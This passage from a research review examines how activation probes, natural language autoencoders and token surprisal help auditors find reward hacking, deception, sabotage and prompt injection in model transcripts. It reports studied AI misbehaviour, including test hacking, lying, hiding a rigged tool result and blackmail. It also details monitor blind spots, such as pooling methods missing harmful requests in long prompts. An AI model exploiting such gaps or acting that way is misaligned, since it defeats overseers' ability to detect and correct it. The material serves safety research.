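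Morales and colleagues present this as a difference between groups of responses, not yet as a lie detector. Any extra computation is also spread over all the added tokens, not just the surprising ones.

### Reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked signs of reward hacking token by token. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on examples of gaming a scoring rule, mixed in different proportions with ordinary instructions. They then trained classifiers on activations from the last four layers to distinguish a version trained only on the hacks from one trained only on ordinary instructions. They used the classifiers to estimate the probability of reward hacking at every token, then averaged these probabilities over the response.

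The monitor worked reasonably well on previously unseen versions trained on a mixture. When the models answered directly, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 to 0.95.

The timing of the signal is less clear. Wilhelm and colleagues say the signal often appears early and persists through the reasoning, but its timing differed across their three models. It started high and then faded in Llama, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when hacks made up 5 or 10% of the training examples, and was more even with larger shares. Each pattern held for chains of thought from 64 to 512 tokens long, so there may be no single part of the reasoning that auditors should check in every model.

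The classifiers' training also limits what they can show about where reward hacking appears in a transcript. The researchers labeled every token from the reward-hacking version as a positive example, including words unrelated to the hack. A classifier could score well by detecting a general difference in style between the two versions, which would produce a signal throughout the text. They also averaged the timing results over blocks of 64 tokens, which would hide a brief spike.

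They did not measure surprisal, which would probably be lower for hacks in the versions trained on more of them.

### Location and predictability compared

| Behaviour | Where it shows | Are the tokens predictable? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice to refuse or comply | End of the prompt and first token of the reasoning | The first token usually is; predictability at the end of the prompt is unmeasured | Fairly strong: probes in four models, and changes to the first token in two |
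| Wording of a refusal | Throughout the refusal | Yes, more than general text | Moderate: consistent in four small models, but refusals are formulaic |
| Compliance with a harmful request | Throughout the reply, especially words that signal willingness to help | Less than refusals | Moderate: may partly reflect open-ended writing |
| Harmful request in a prompt | Readable at the request, but more reliable over the whole prompt | Unmeasured for single tokens; entropy trends depend on the model | Moderate: sequence methods work in three models, but entropy trends fail on harmless lookalikes |
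| Deception | Mostly unlocated; in the final answer for one model | Depends on the model and its training | Weak: mostly averages over whole responses |
| Reward hacking | Early, late or throughout, depending on the model | Unmeasured | Weak: labels identify the model version, not the tokens involved in the hack |

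## Can surprisal tell an auditor which activations to read?

Almost none of the experiments on refusal, deception and reward hacking measured surprisal at the tokens that revealed the behaviour. Torrielli and colleagues measured it at every position in thousands of transcripts and tested whether surprisal, or any of twelve other quantities, predicts which activations will reveal a threat to an auditor. Surprisal was nearly useless, and a simple rule based on the layout of the conversation did much better. But the study is less decisive than this suggests, partly because of how it defined a useful explanation.

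### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the method needs a reconstructor because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check an explanation directly. They can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

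Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser would start out writing readable English. They then used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser wrote explanations of an activation h, and training favoured those from which the reconstructor's estimate ĥ came closest to h. The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

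FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

This training doesn't reward explanations for being true. They usually get the theme right but often get details wrong. For a text about Korean history, one explanation included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust repeated themes more than single claims.

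The explanations also take a lot of compute. A model can read a whole transcript in one pass, but the verbaliser has to write each explanation token by token. The Claude versions write about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than that. The open versions that Torrielli and colleagues used write about 130 tokens per activation, so they would need 1.3 million for the same transcript.

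Researchers have therefore chosen positions by convention, which can miss important evidence. To find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, this detected suspicion less often than reading the response did. The model sometimes stated its suspicion, but only in a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the explanations of nearby tokens didn't mention it.

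In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) gave small models transcripts of coding agents and looked for signs that the models had detected reward hacking. Explanations of activations at eight evenly spaced positions mostly described the local format, such as command-line output. On one task, the explanations were almost the same for an agent that hacked the test and one that solved the task honestly. Choosing positions by the model's attention didn't help. Asking the model whether the agent had reward-hacked and explaining the activation at its answer worked at least as well. Bowkis and Africa called for better ways to select positions and suggested information theory as one source of ideas.

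### Thirteen signals and 4.7 million explanations

Torrielli and colleagues explained every position first, then checked which signals would have found the useful explanations. They generated 4,705,657 explanations with the verbalisers for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The transcripts came from four datasets:

- **OpenPromptInjection:** a user message contains some data, such as a film review, followed by an attacker's instruction. There is no reply.
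- **Tensor Trust:** people try to hijack a model that has instructions to protect an access code.
- **Liars' Bench:** the model under study lies in some conversations and is honest in others. This dataset covers only Gemma-3-27B and Llama.
- **Taboo models:** the researchers fine-tuned copies of the four models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it.

This gives 14 combinations of dataset and model. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each explanation without seeing the transcript. It answered one yes-or-no question per dataset, such as whether the explanation indicated that the model was lying or concealing something. A position counts as relevant if the judge answered yes.

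Four of the 13 signals come from the model's predictions: surprisal, entropy, the variance of surprisal across possible next tokens, and the change in the prediction from one position to the next. Four describe the model's attention, and five describe the activation itself, such as its length or how much it differs from the previous position's activation. The researchers also tested 234 weighted mixtures of two signals.

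The table gives AUROCs over all positions in each dataset. For surprisal and entropy, a value below 0.5 means relevant positions tended to have lower scores. The column for the best single signal reverses such values, so higher is always better.

| Dataset | Model | Surprisal | Entropy | Best single signal | Chat structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.511 | 0.372 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
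| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.506 | 0.397 | 0.685 | 0.759 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.635 | 0.774 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.513 | 0.451 | 0.673 | 0.819 |
| Tensor Trust | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.522 | 0.510 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.629 | 0.598 | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.658 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.612 | 0.611 | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Liars' Bench | Gemma-3-27B | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.915 |
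| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.943 |
| Taboo models | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.522 | 0.566 | 0.796 | 0.850 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.504 | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.850 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.571 | 0.604 | 0.651 | 0.831 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.491 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.904 |

### Surprisal does little better than chance

On OpenPromptInjection, surprisal did not help identify the relevant positions in any of the four models. An injected instruction is usually fluent text, so most of its words are no harder to predict than the words around them. Relevant positions had lower entropy than the rest, so an auditor who started where the model was most uncertain would do worse than one who chose positions at random.

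On Liars' Bench, relevant positions tended to have higher surprisal and entropy. For Gemma-3-27B, entropy's AUROC was 0.700, close to the best signal's. In the taboo models, entropy was slightly higher at relevant positions, perhaps because a model withholding a word is uncertain at the point where that word would go. Surprisal was indistinguishable from chance in two of those four models. Both measures were moderately informative on Tensor Trust, except in Qwen.

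Outside Tensor Trust, entropy was further from chance than surprisal in all ten combinations. But the direction of entropy's effect reverses between datasets, so an auditor would need to know whether to rank high-entropy or low-entropy positions first for each kind of threat.

No signal based on the model's predictions was the strongest in any of the 14 combinations. Activation signals were strongest in 11 and attention signals in the other three. However, the verbaliser reads the same vector that most of the activation signals come from, so these signals may partly identify activations that are easy to describe in words rather than positions that are important.

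These AUROCs don't show how useful surprisal would be to an auditor who can read only a few explanations. Suppose 30 of 1,000 positions are relevant. If the three most surprising positions are all relevant and surprisal ranks the other 27 relevant positions no better than chance, the AUROC is (3 × 1 + 27 × 0.5)/30, or 0.55. That is only slightly better than chance, but the auditor would succeed with the first explanation.

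In seven of the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust, the strongest single signal's top-ranked position was irrelevant in every transcript. That position was often the first token or another token whose activation always contains a few huge values. Torrielli and colleagues report results at small budgets for the strongest signal, the selected mixture and chat structure, but not for surprisal.

The paper's formula for surprisal also raises doubt, because it pairs each token with the prediction for the one after it. If the code corrects the mismatch, the direction of the shift would probably have little effect on how well surprisal separates an injected passage from its surroundings, but it could change which of two neighbouring positions ranks higher. If the code follows the formula literally, it measures how unlikely the model rated an immediate repeat of each token, and the near-chance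 results would then be very weak evidence about surprisal. Entropy doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on which token came next.

### A rule that uses only the layout

Chat structure did better than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. The rule is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each position a probability of being relevant. Its inputs are:

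- the role of the text, such as system message, user message or final reply;
- whether the token comes before the reply, within it, or in the run of template markers between the two;
- how far along the token is, both in the transcript and in its own part of it.

The full rule doesn't use the words themselves. Position in the transcript was not enough on its own. It gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58 on OpenPromptInjection, while the full rule gave 0.76 to 0.82.

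Surprisal may help distinguish between positions in the same part of a conversation. When Torrielli and colleagues compared only positions with the same role and a similar place in the transcript, surprisal's average AUROC rose from 0.546 to 0.581, and entropy's from 0.585 to 0.607. These averages are slightly inflated because any value below 0.5 was subtracted from 1. The study didn't test a rule that combines chat structure with surprisal, so it doesn't show how much surprisal would add.

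The comparison also favours chat structure in one respect. The researchers trained the regression on the judge's answers for four fifths of the transcripts in a dataset and tested it on the rest. The regression could therefore learn a separate weight for each role and part of the conversation, whereas the researchers fitted only the direction for each signal. An auditor looking for a new kind of threat would not have the judge's answers, and would first have to explain and judge a sample of transcripts.

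Chat structure can select positions without running the model, which Torrielli and colleagues present as an advantage. This probably saves little computation in practice, so the main argument for chat structure is its accuracy. To explain an activation, an auditor already has to run about two thirds of the model's layers over the transcript up to that position. Computing surprisal also requires the remaining layers, but for a transcript of ordinary length, running them takes much less computation than generating even a few explanations.

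### Compared with choosing at random

Random selection is a stronger competitor than it may seem. If a share r of positions is relevant and an auditor explains k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one relevant position is approximately:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Fifty random picks from 1,000 positions have about a 78% chance of including at least one relevant position if 30 are relevant, and a 48% chance if only 13 are. The formula allows the same position to be picked twice, but an auditor would choose fifty different positions, which raises the chances to 79% and 49%.

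Thirteen in 1,000 is close to the share of relevant positions on Liars' Bench. Torrielli and colleagues give 1.3% as the lowest share outside Tensor Trust, but their results table lists 1.0% for Gemma-3-27B on Liars' Bench. At 1.0%, fifty different picks would include at least one relevant position only 40% of the time.

The researchers' own comparison uses a budget of 5% of each transcript. An audit succeeds if at least one of the chosen explanations is relevant, and the table gives the success rate as a share of the rate from explaining every position:

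| Dataset | Random choice | Chat structure | Chat structure, three relevant explanations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The often-quoted figure of 95.8% is therefore the lowest of the three, not their average. On Liars' Bench, chat structure reached 81.3%.

The formula reproduces the random baseline well. An OpenPromptInjection transcript has about 140 positions, so sampling 5% of them gives seven explanations. On average, 18.4% of positions are relevant, so the chance that at least one of the seven is relevant is 1 − 0.816⁷, or 76%. On Tensor Trust, between 68% and 86% of positions are relevant, so almost any choice succeeds and selection can't improve much on chance.

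Chat structure helped most on the taboo models, where it raised the success rate by 36 percentage points. Across the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust, an auditor who chose eight positions per transcript to explain would find about four relevant ones using chat structure, three using the best mixture of signals, and one or two choosing at random.

The requirement of three relevant explanations matters because single claims are often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated claims. An auditor who does so needs more than one explanation, which considerably reduces the benefit of a 5% budget. Ranking by surprisal could make repeated claims harder to find, because surprising tokens may be far apart and the auditor would then have to explain the neighbouring tokens as well.

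These transcripts were short, so it is hard to know what would happen in an agent's transcript with tens of thousands of positions. If 1.3% of positions were still relevant, a random 5% would almost certainly include at least one, since 5% of 10,000 positions is 500 picks. But if only 13 positions were relevant, a random 5% would include at least one about half the time, however long the transcript was. Good selection is most valuable for finding a brief lie in a long and otherwise ordinary transcript, the case the study covers least.

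### Relevant explanations without misbehaviour

The judge labels each explanation by whether it mentions the right subject. In three of the four datasets, an explanation can mention it without revealing any misbehaviour.

On OpenPromptInjection, the system message states the model's real task, and the judge often marked explanations of this message as relevant even though it contains no attack. In all four models, explanations were relevant more often at positions in the system message (28 to 47% of the time) than at positions in the attacker's text (22 to 34%). A rule trained on these labels could therefore get a high success rate partly by selecting the system message. The labels were far more meaningful within the user message, where explanations were 13 to 66 times as likely to be relevant inside the attacker's text as outside it.

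On Tensor Trust, a model that is just following its instructions to protect the code can also satisfy the judge. Explanations were relevant less often when an attack had succeeded than when it had failed. Two of surprisal's best results came from this dataset, so they are weak evidence that surprisal finds attacks.

Most of the relevant positions on Liars' Bench came from conversations where the system prompt told the model to lie (86% for Llama and 56% for Gemma). For Llama, two thirds of relevant positions were in a system message, where an auditor could learn as much by reading the instruction. Explanations in lying replies were eight or nine times as likely to be relevant as those in honest replies, but even in lying replies only 3 to 5% of positions were relevant. The lying replies are the best place in the study to test whether lies show up at surprising tokens, but Torrielli and colleagues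 don't report surprisal's AUROC for them separately.

The taboo models provide the cleanest labels. The secret word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, yet it appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27% of positions. When differently trained copies of a model were given the same prompt, the verbaliser's explanations included the copy's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that can't have come from the text. On these models, surprisal's AUROC averaged only 0.52, where chance is 0.5.

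Two other papers give further reasons not to assume that a relevant explanation is accurate. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that methods of this kind can succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the model's activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested two of the verbalisers that Torrielli and colleagues used. A language model had to pick the true description of a conversation from similar false ones. When it read the verbalisers' explanations, it closed only 12% of the gap between an uninformed choice and a perfect one for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100% when it read the transcript.

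Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A position can therefore contain exactly what an auditor needs and still count as irrelevant in a study like this one. A relevant explanation also doesn't prove that the model used the information.

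### Threats in fixed places

Chat structure works well when a threat usually appears in the same part of a conversation, as it does in these datasets. In OpenPromptInjection, the attack always follows the data in the user message. If an attack could be in any of the hundred files an agent reads, the role of the text would narrow the search to those files but no further.

The study also contains little text that the models wrote themselves. OpenPromptInjection has no replies, and much of the text in the other datasets comes from system prompts and users. The hypothesis is most plausible for unlikely tokens that the model itself chose, but most of the surprising tokens in the study are in text the model didn't write. The results therefore can't rule out that surprisal works better on the model's own writing.

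Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the best positions to read depend on what the auditor is looking for. Working with Qwen3-8B, they averaged activations from up to 256 neighbouring positions so that they needed fewer explanations. In models with a secret word, explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and averaging over more positions made the word harder to find. In another test, the model made up information that a broken tool had failed to retrieve. Explanations were about equally likely to mention the fabrication at any position in the made-up text, and averaging helped until the window became longer than that text.

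Neither pattern is a reason to use surprisal to choose which activations to read. The assistant's turn opens with a template marker that is the same in every conversation, so an auditor can find it from the layout. Once an auditor finds the passage in the made-up text, they can explain any token in it.

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits the hypothesis better. Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanation of the token where it gave that answer referred to deception, but the explanations of the tokens before it did not. An auditor would have had to choose that token, and surprisal might not have pointed to it, because the model had already worked out 491 before it called the tool and may have found its own answer easy to predict.

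## How should monitors divide their effort across a transcript?

An auditor needs a rule for choosing positions only if examining all of them would take too much compute. For probes, it doesn't. A linear probe takes about 8,200 operations per token for activations of length 4,096, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes around 14.5 billion operations to process the same token. These are the approximate amounts of extra work for a transcript of 10,000 tokens:

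| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on every token | 82 million operations, under 1% of what the model spends on one token |
| Second model reading the transcript once | 10,000 tokens read |
| Written explanation of every activation, at 500 tokens each | 5 million tokens written |
| Resampling at every position, with 30 continuations to the end | 1.5 billion tokens written |

Skipping the predictable tokens would therefore save almost no work for a probe, but it could save some for a second model and a lot for explanations and resampling.

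### What laboratories spend

Running a probe in a live service takes more computing capacity than its arithmetic alone requires. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model with 501 billion. With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of the GPUs. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe, because the total was divided among five GPUs instead of four.

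Monitoring with a second model usually costs much more than monitoring with probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of a service. The paper's probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Anthropic's original classifiers for Claude's inputs and outputs added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its released Astra model for misalignment, and says this takes significant compute.

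Laboratories reduce these costs by monitoring in stages. A cheap monitor screens everything and passes a share α to an expensive one, so the average cost per item is:

C = c_cheap + α × c_expensive

*StepShield* (2026) applies this to the steps an AI agent takes. Fixed text rules settle 74.2% of steps at no cost, and a language model judges the rest at $0.0003 each. Monitoring 1,000 steps then costs about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the language model judges them all.

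Anthropic's two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) was about as robust as a single strong classifier and had 5.4 times less overhead. Anthropic then made the first stage a linear probe on Claude's own activations, and *Exstill* puts the overhead of that version at roughly 1% of compute. Kramár and colleagues also use a probe first, and send a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score is not clearly low or high. Their combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

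### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token still has to turn thousands of scores into one verdict, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the scores, and maximum pooling takes the highest. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights:

s = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a processed version of the activation at token j, v · yⱼ is that token's score, and q determines its weight. A fourth method, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) calls the max of rolling means, averages the scores within short windows and takes the highest average.

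Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −2 and harmful ones a score of 6, and raises an alarm if the pooled score is above 0. With attention pooling, a token that scores 6 gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. These are the pooled scores for a harmful request of ten consecutive tokens, and for a harmless text in which one stray token scores 6:

| Pooling method | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
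|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Attention | 0.84 | −1.96 | −1.59 |
| Best ten-token window | 6 | 6 | −1.20 |

Averaging misses the request in both texts. Attention pooling finds it among 1,000 tokens but not among 100,000, where the ordinary tokens together outweigh it. Maximum pooling finds it in both but also raises a false alarm over the stray token. The ten-token window finds the request in both texts and avoids the false alarm, because the stray token's neighbours pull the window's average down.

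Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put harmful requests into very long prompts full of code. They had trained their probes only on short prompts. The mean probe missed 99.13% of the attacks, and the attention probe missed 87.88%. A probe based on maximum scores missed only 0.4%, but it flagged 7.76% of harmless long prompts. A probe that used attention pooling within ten-token windows missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts.

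The best method also depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread across the text, probes that read every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for probes that read only the last token. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the last-token probes did better.

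In one sycophancy example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply places it in either Germany or Kyrgyzstan. The replies differ only in the last word, so mean pooling dilutes the difference. An attention probe put 38% of its weight on that word in one reply. Bajwa and Poesio didn't measure surprisal, but a word that repeats the user's claim may be easy to predict.

A probe trained at one position may also fail at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions learned from last tokens by applying them to every token and taking the maximum score. The directions did worse this way in all six comparisons, losing as much as 0.10 in AUROC. This fits the finding that probes trained on the last token of a prompt gave high scores to other tokens in harmless prompts.

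### Probes that read several tokens together

Pooling usually combines scores that a probe computes for each token separately. A probe can also look for patterns across tokens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on sabotage by AI agents. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. They then gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "No." and "Yes."

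Two kinds of probe read a single token at the end of the answer. The other two read all the tokens of the added question and answer. One of these was a small transformer, and the other used the average of the activations and how they varied together. The table shows the share of sabotage steps that each detected at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Probe | Tokens read | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
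|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small neural network | One | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Small transformer | Several | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| Average and covariance | Several | 64.5% | 29.1% |

On Kimi K3, probes that read several tokens did much better than single-token probes. Both multi-token probes had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the single-token ones. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe detected the most. Size doesn't explain the Kimi K3 result, since the small transformer had 8.1 million parameters and the single-token neural networks had 11.0 million in total. But the multi-token probes also combined information from six layers, while the others treated each layer separately, so the advantage may not come only from reading more tokens.

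All four probes in this experiment read the added question and answer, so the experiment doesn't compare positions in the agent's own text. Reading there avoids the selection problem, because the model gathers the relevant information from the transcript when it processes the question, and the auditor always reads the same place. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on these tasks, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

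Alfano and colleagues scored every token of the transcript. Their probe updates a small memory as it goes, so each score also depends on earlier tokens. A language model divided the training transcripts into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each passage as harmful or harmless. The researchers chose to label passages rather than tokens because an alert during the reasoning that leads to a harmful command is useful, but it would count as a mistake if only the command were labelled harmful.

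With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor based on Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained specifically on cyber misuse, and text monitors did better on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. Still, the probe can clearly direct an auditor to a passage. A high score marks the point where the evidence so far is enough to trigger an alarm, which may be well after the model settled on an action.

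### Sentences carry the meaning

A monitor that reads the chain of thought needs more than isolated tokens. Korbak and colleagues give examples of what misbehaving models write, including "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The word "hack" alone might alert an auditor, but an auditor who saw only "transferring" and "website" couldn't tell that the model had obeyed an instruction planted in a web page.

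An auditor could use surprising tokens to choose which sentences to read in full, but this would save less reading than the small share of tokens suggests. Sentences averaged about 29 tokens in the mathematics solutions that Bogdan and colleagues resampled. If the most surprising 5% of tokens were scattered at random, 77% of 29-token sentences would contain at least one. Even the top 1% would select a quarter of the sentences. Clustering would reduce these shares, but the top 5% of tokens could still select a large part of the text.

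A monitor that judges each step separately may also spend much of its effort on steps that don't matter. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that many steps seem to be fluent text the model keeps writing after it has settled on its answer.

### What the reasoning has to reveal

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when reading a chain of thought can help at all. They use mutual information, written I, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If δ is the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt, then:

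0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The term under the square root is the information about cheating that the reasoning adds to what the prompt gives. If it is 0.005 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

Because cheating is a property of the output, the reasoning can help only if it contains information about the output. But that isn't enough:

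I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The reasoning might reveal the variable names the program will use, which belong to the last term, but nothing about cheating. It can also be misleading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even though the derivation it shows is wrong.

On average, a token in the reasoning can add no more information about whether the model is cheating than the token's entropy. A nearly certain token therefore adds almost nothing, which supports part of the hypothesis. But a high-entropy token can also add nothing, as when the model chooses between synonyms.

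Even the part that supports the hypothesis assumes a monitor that knows exactly how the model behaves on every prompt. Suppose a model always cheats on a certain task and always writes "Let's hack" first. That ideal monitor can predict the cheating from the prompt, so the reasoning adds no information, and "hack" has a surprisal close to zero. A real monitor doesn't know the model's habits, so "Let's hack" could be its only evidence of the cheating.

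Anwar and colleagues identify two reasons why real monitors do worse than the ideal one. A monitor may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the output, or it may misjudge whether that output counts as cheating. They expect the second error to be larger with current models. If so, using a more capable monitor or giving each passage more thought may help more than choosing passages better.

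Training can also make reasoning both easier to monitor and more predictable. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models with reinforcement learning. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of positive cases a monitor flagged by the share of negative cases it cleared. Gains in this measure tended to go with lower entropy in the models' responses.

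### Influences that the answer leaves out

A monitor with a limited budget also has to choose between the reasoning and the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint:

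| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would reveal about a third of these influences, while reading only the reasoning would reveal 88%. The share that appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% in Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% in Step-3.5-Flash.

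Keyword matching misses paraphrases, and words on Young's lists, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", can occur for other reasons, especially in reasoning thousands of tokens long. The gap may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it is large enough to justify reading the reasoning first.

### Four ways to use a limited budget

| Policy | Preparation | Works best when | Main weakness |
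|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | None | Evidence is common, or the auditor wants to estimate how common it is | Usually misses rare evidence |
| Surprisal | Token probabilities | Misbehaviour is rare for the model and shows in its own words | Close to chance in most existing tests |
| Chat structure | Labelled examples, or knowledge of where a threat appears | Threats appear in predictable parts of a conversation | Can't separate passages within a long message |
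| Cheap full pass, then closer reading | A trained probe or another cheap monitor | The auditor knows what kind of harm to look for | The second stage never sees what the first one misses |

For a familiar harm, the best choice is a low-compute pass over every token. Laboratories already use this method, which takes a small fraction of the compute of a second model. But harmful passages can be missed at each stage. If the first stage catches 93% of them and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 84%. The first stage can also take a lot of preparation. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million labelled passages.

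For a new kind of threat, an auditor has no labels for training a selection rule. Chat structure is then a reasonable starting point, since the auditor can still read the reasoning that precedes the answer. Surprisal needs no labels either, but chat structure usually did much better in the study of written explanations. Any fixed selection rule leaves some positions unexamined, so the auditor should also check some chosen at random.

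The staged systems that laboratories describe choose which prompts, replies or steps to examine more closely, not which activations to explain. A probe's scores could in principle also guide the choice of activations, by directing the compute-intensive explanation tool to the highest-scoring passages. Torrielli and colleagues did not compare surprisal with a probe trained to recognise the threat. For an auditor who already has such a probe, surprisal would be useful only if it found positions that the probe missed.

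## What experiment would settle the question?

Nobody has measured how much a safety outcome, such as whether a model cheats on a test, depends on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A small team could measure this with models and transcripts that other researchers have released.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has the closest measurement so far. It took correct math solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice, and let the model finish by always taking its most likely token. A token counted as causal if replacing it made the answer wrong. The paper then ranked the tokens of 500 solutions by entropy and by two scores that estimate each token's effect on the answer. At every cut-off, the entropy ranking found fewer causal tokens than either score. But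 the test treats a second choice with a probability of 0.1% like one with 40%, so it includes replacements that the model would almost never choose.

*TIDE* (2026) found, also in mathematics, that disturbing the 5% of tokens that scored highest on a mixture of entropy and another signal lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, while disturbing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2 points.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also used resampling to study a safety behaviour, testing four models in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences that planned the blackmail affected the outcome more than sentences about the model's own survival, which had almost no effect. None of these experiments tested the role of surprisal.

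### The proposed measure

Let Bₜ be the chance, after the first t tokens, that the transcript will end in the bad behaviour. The effect of token t is the squared change in that chance:

eₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)²

The team would rank the tokens of a transcript from most to least surprising and calculate the share of the total effect in the top k%:

C(k) = (sum of eₜ over the top k% of tokens) / (sum of eₜ over all tokens)

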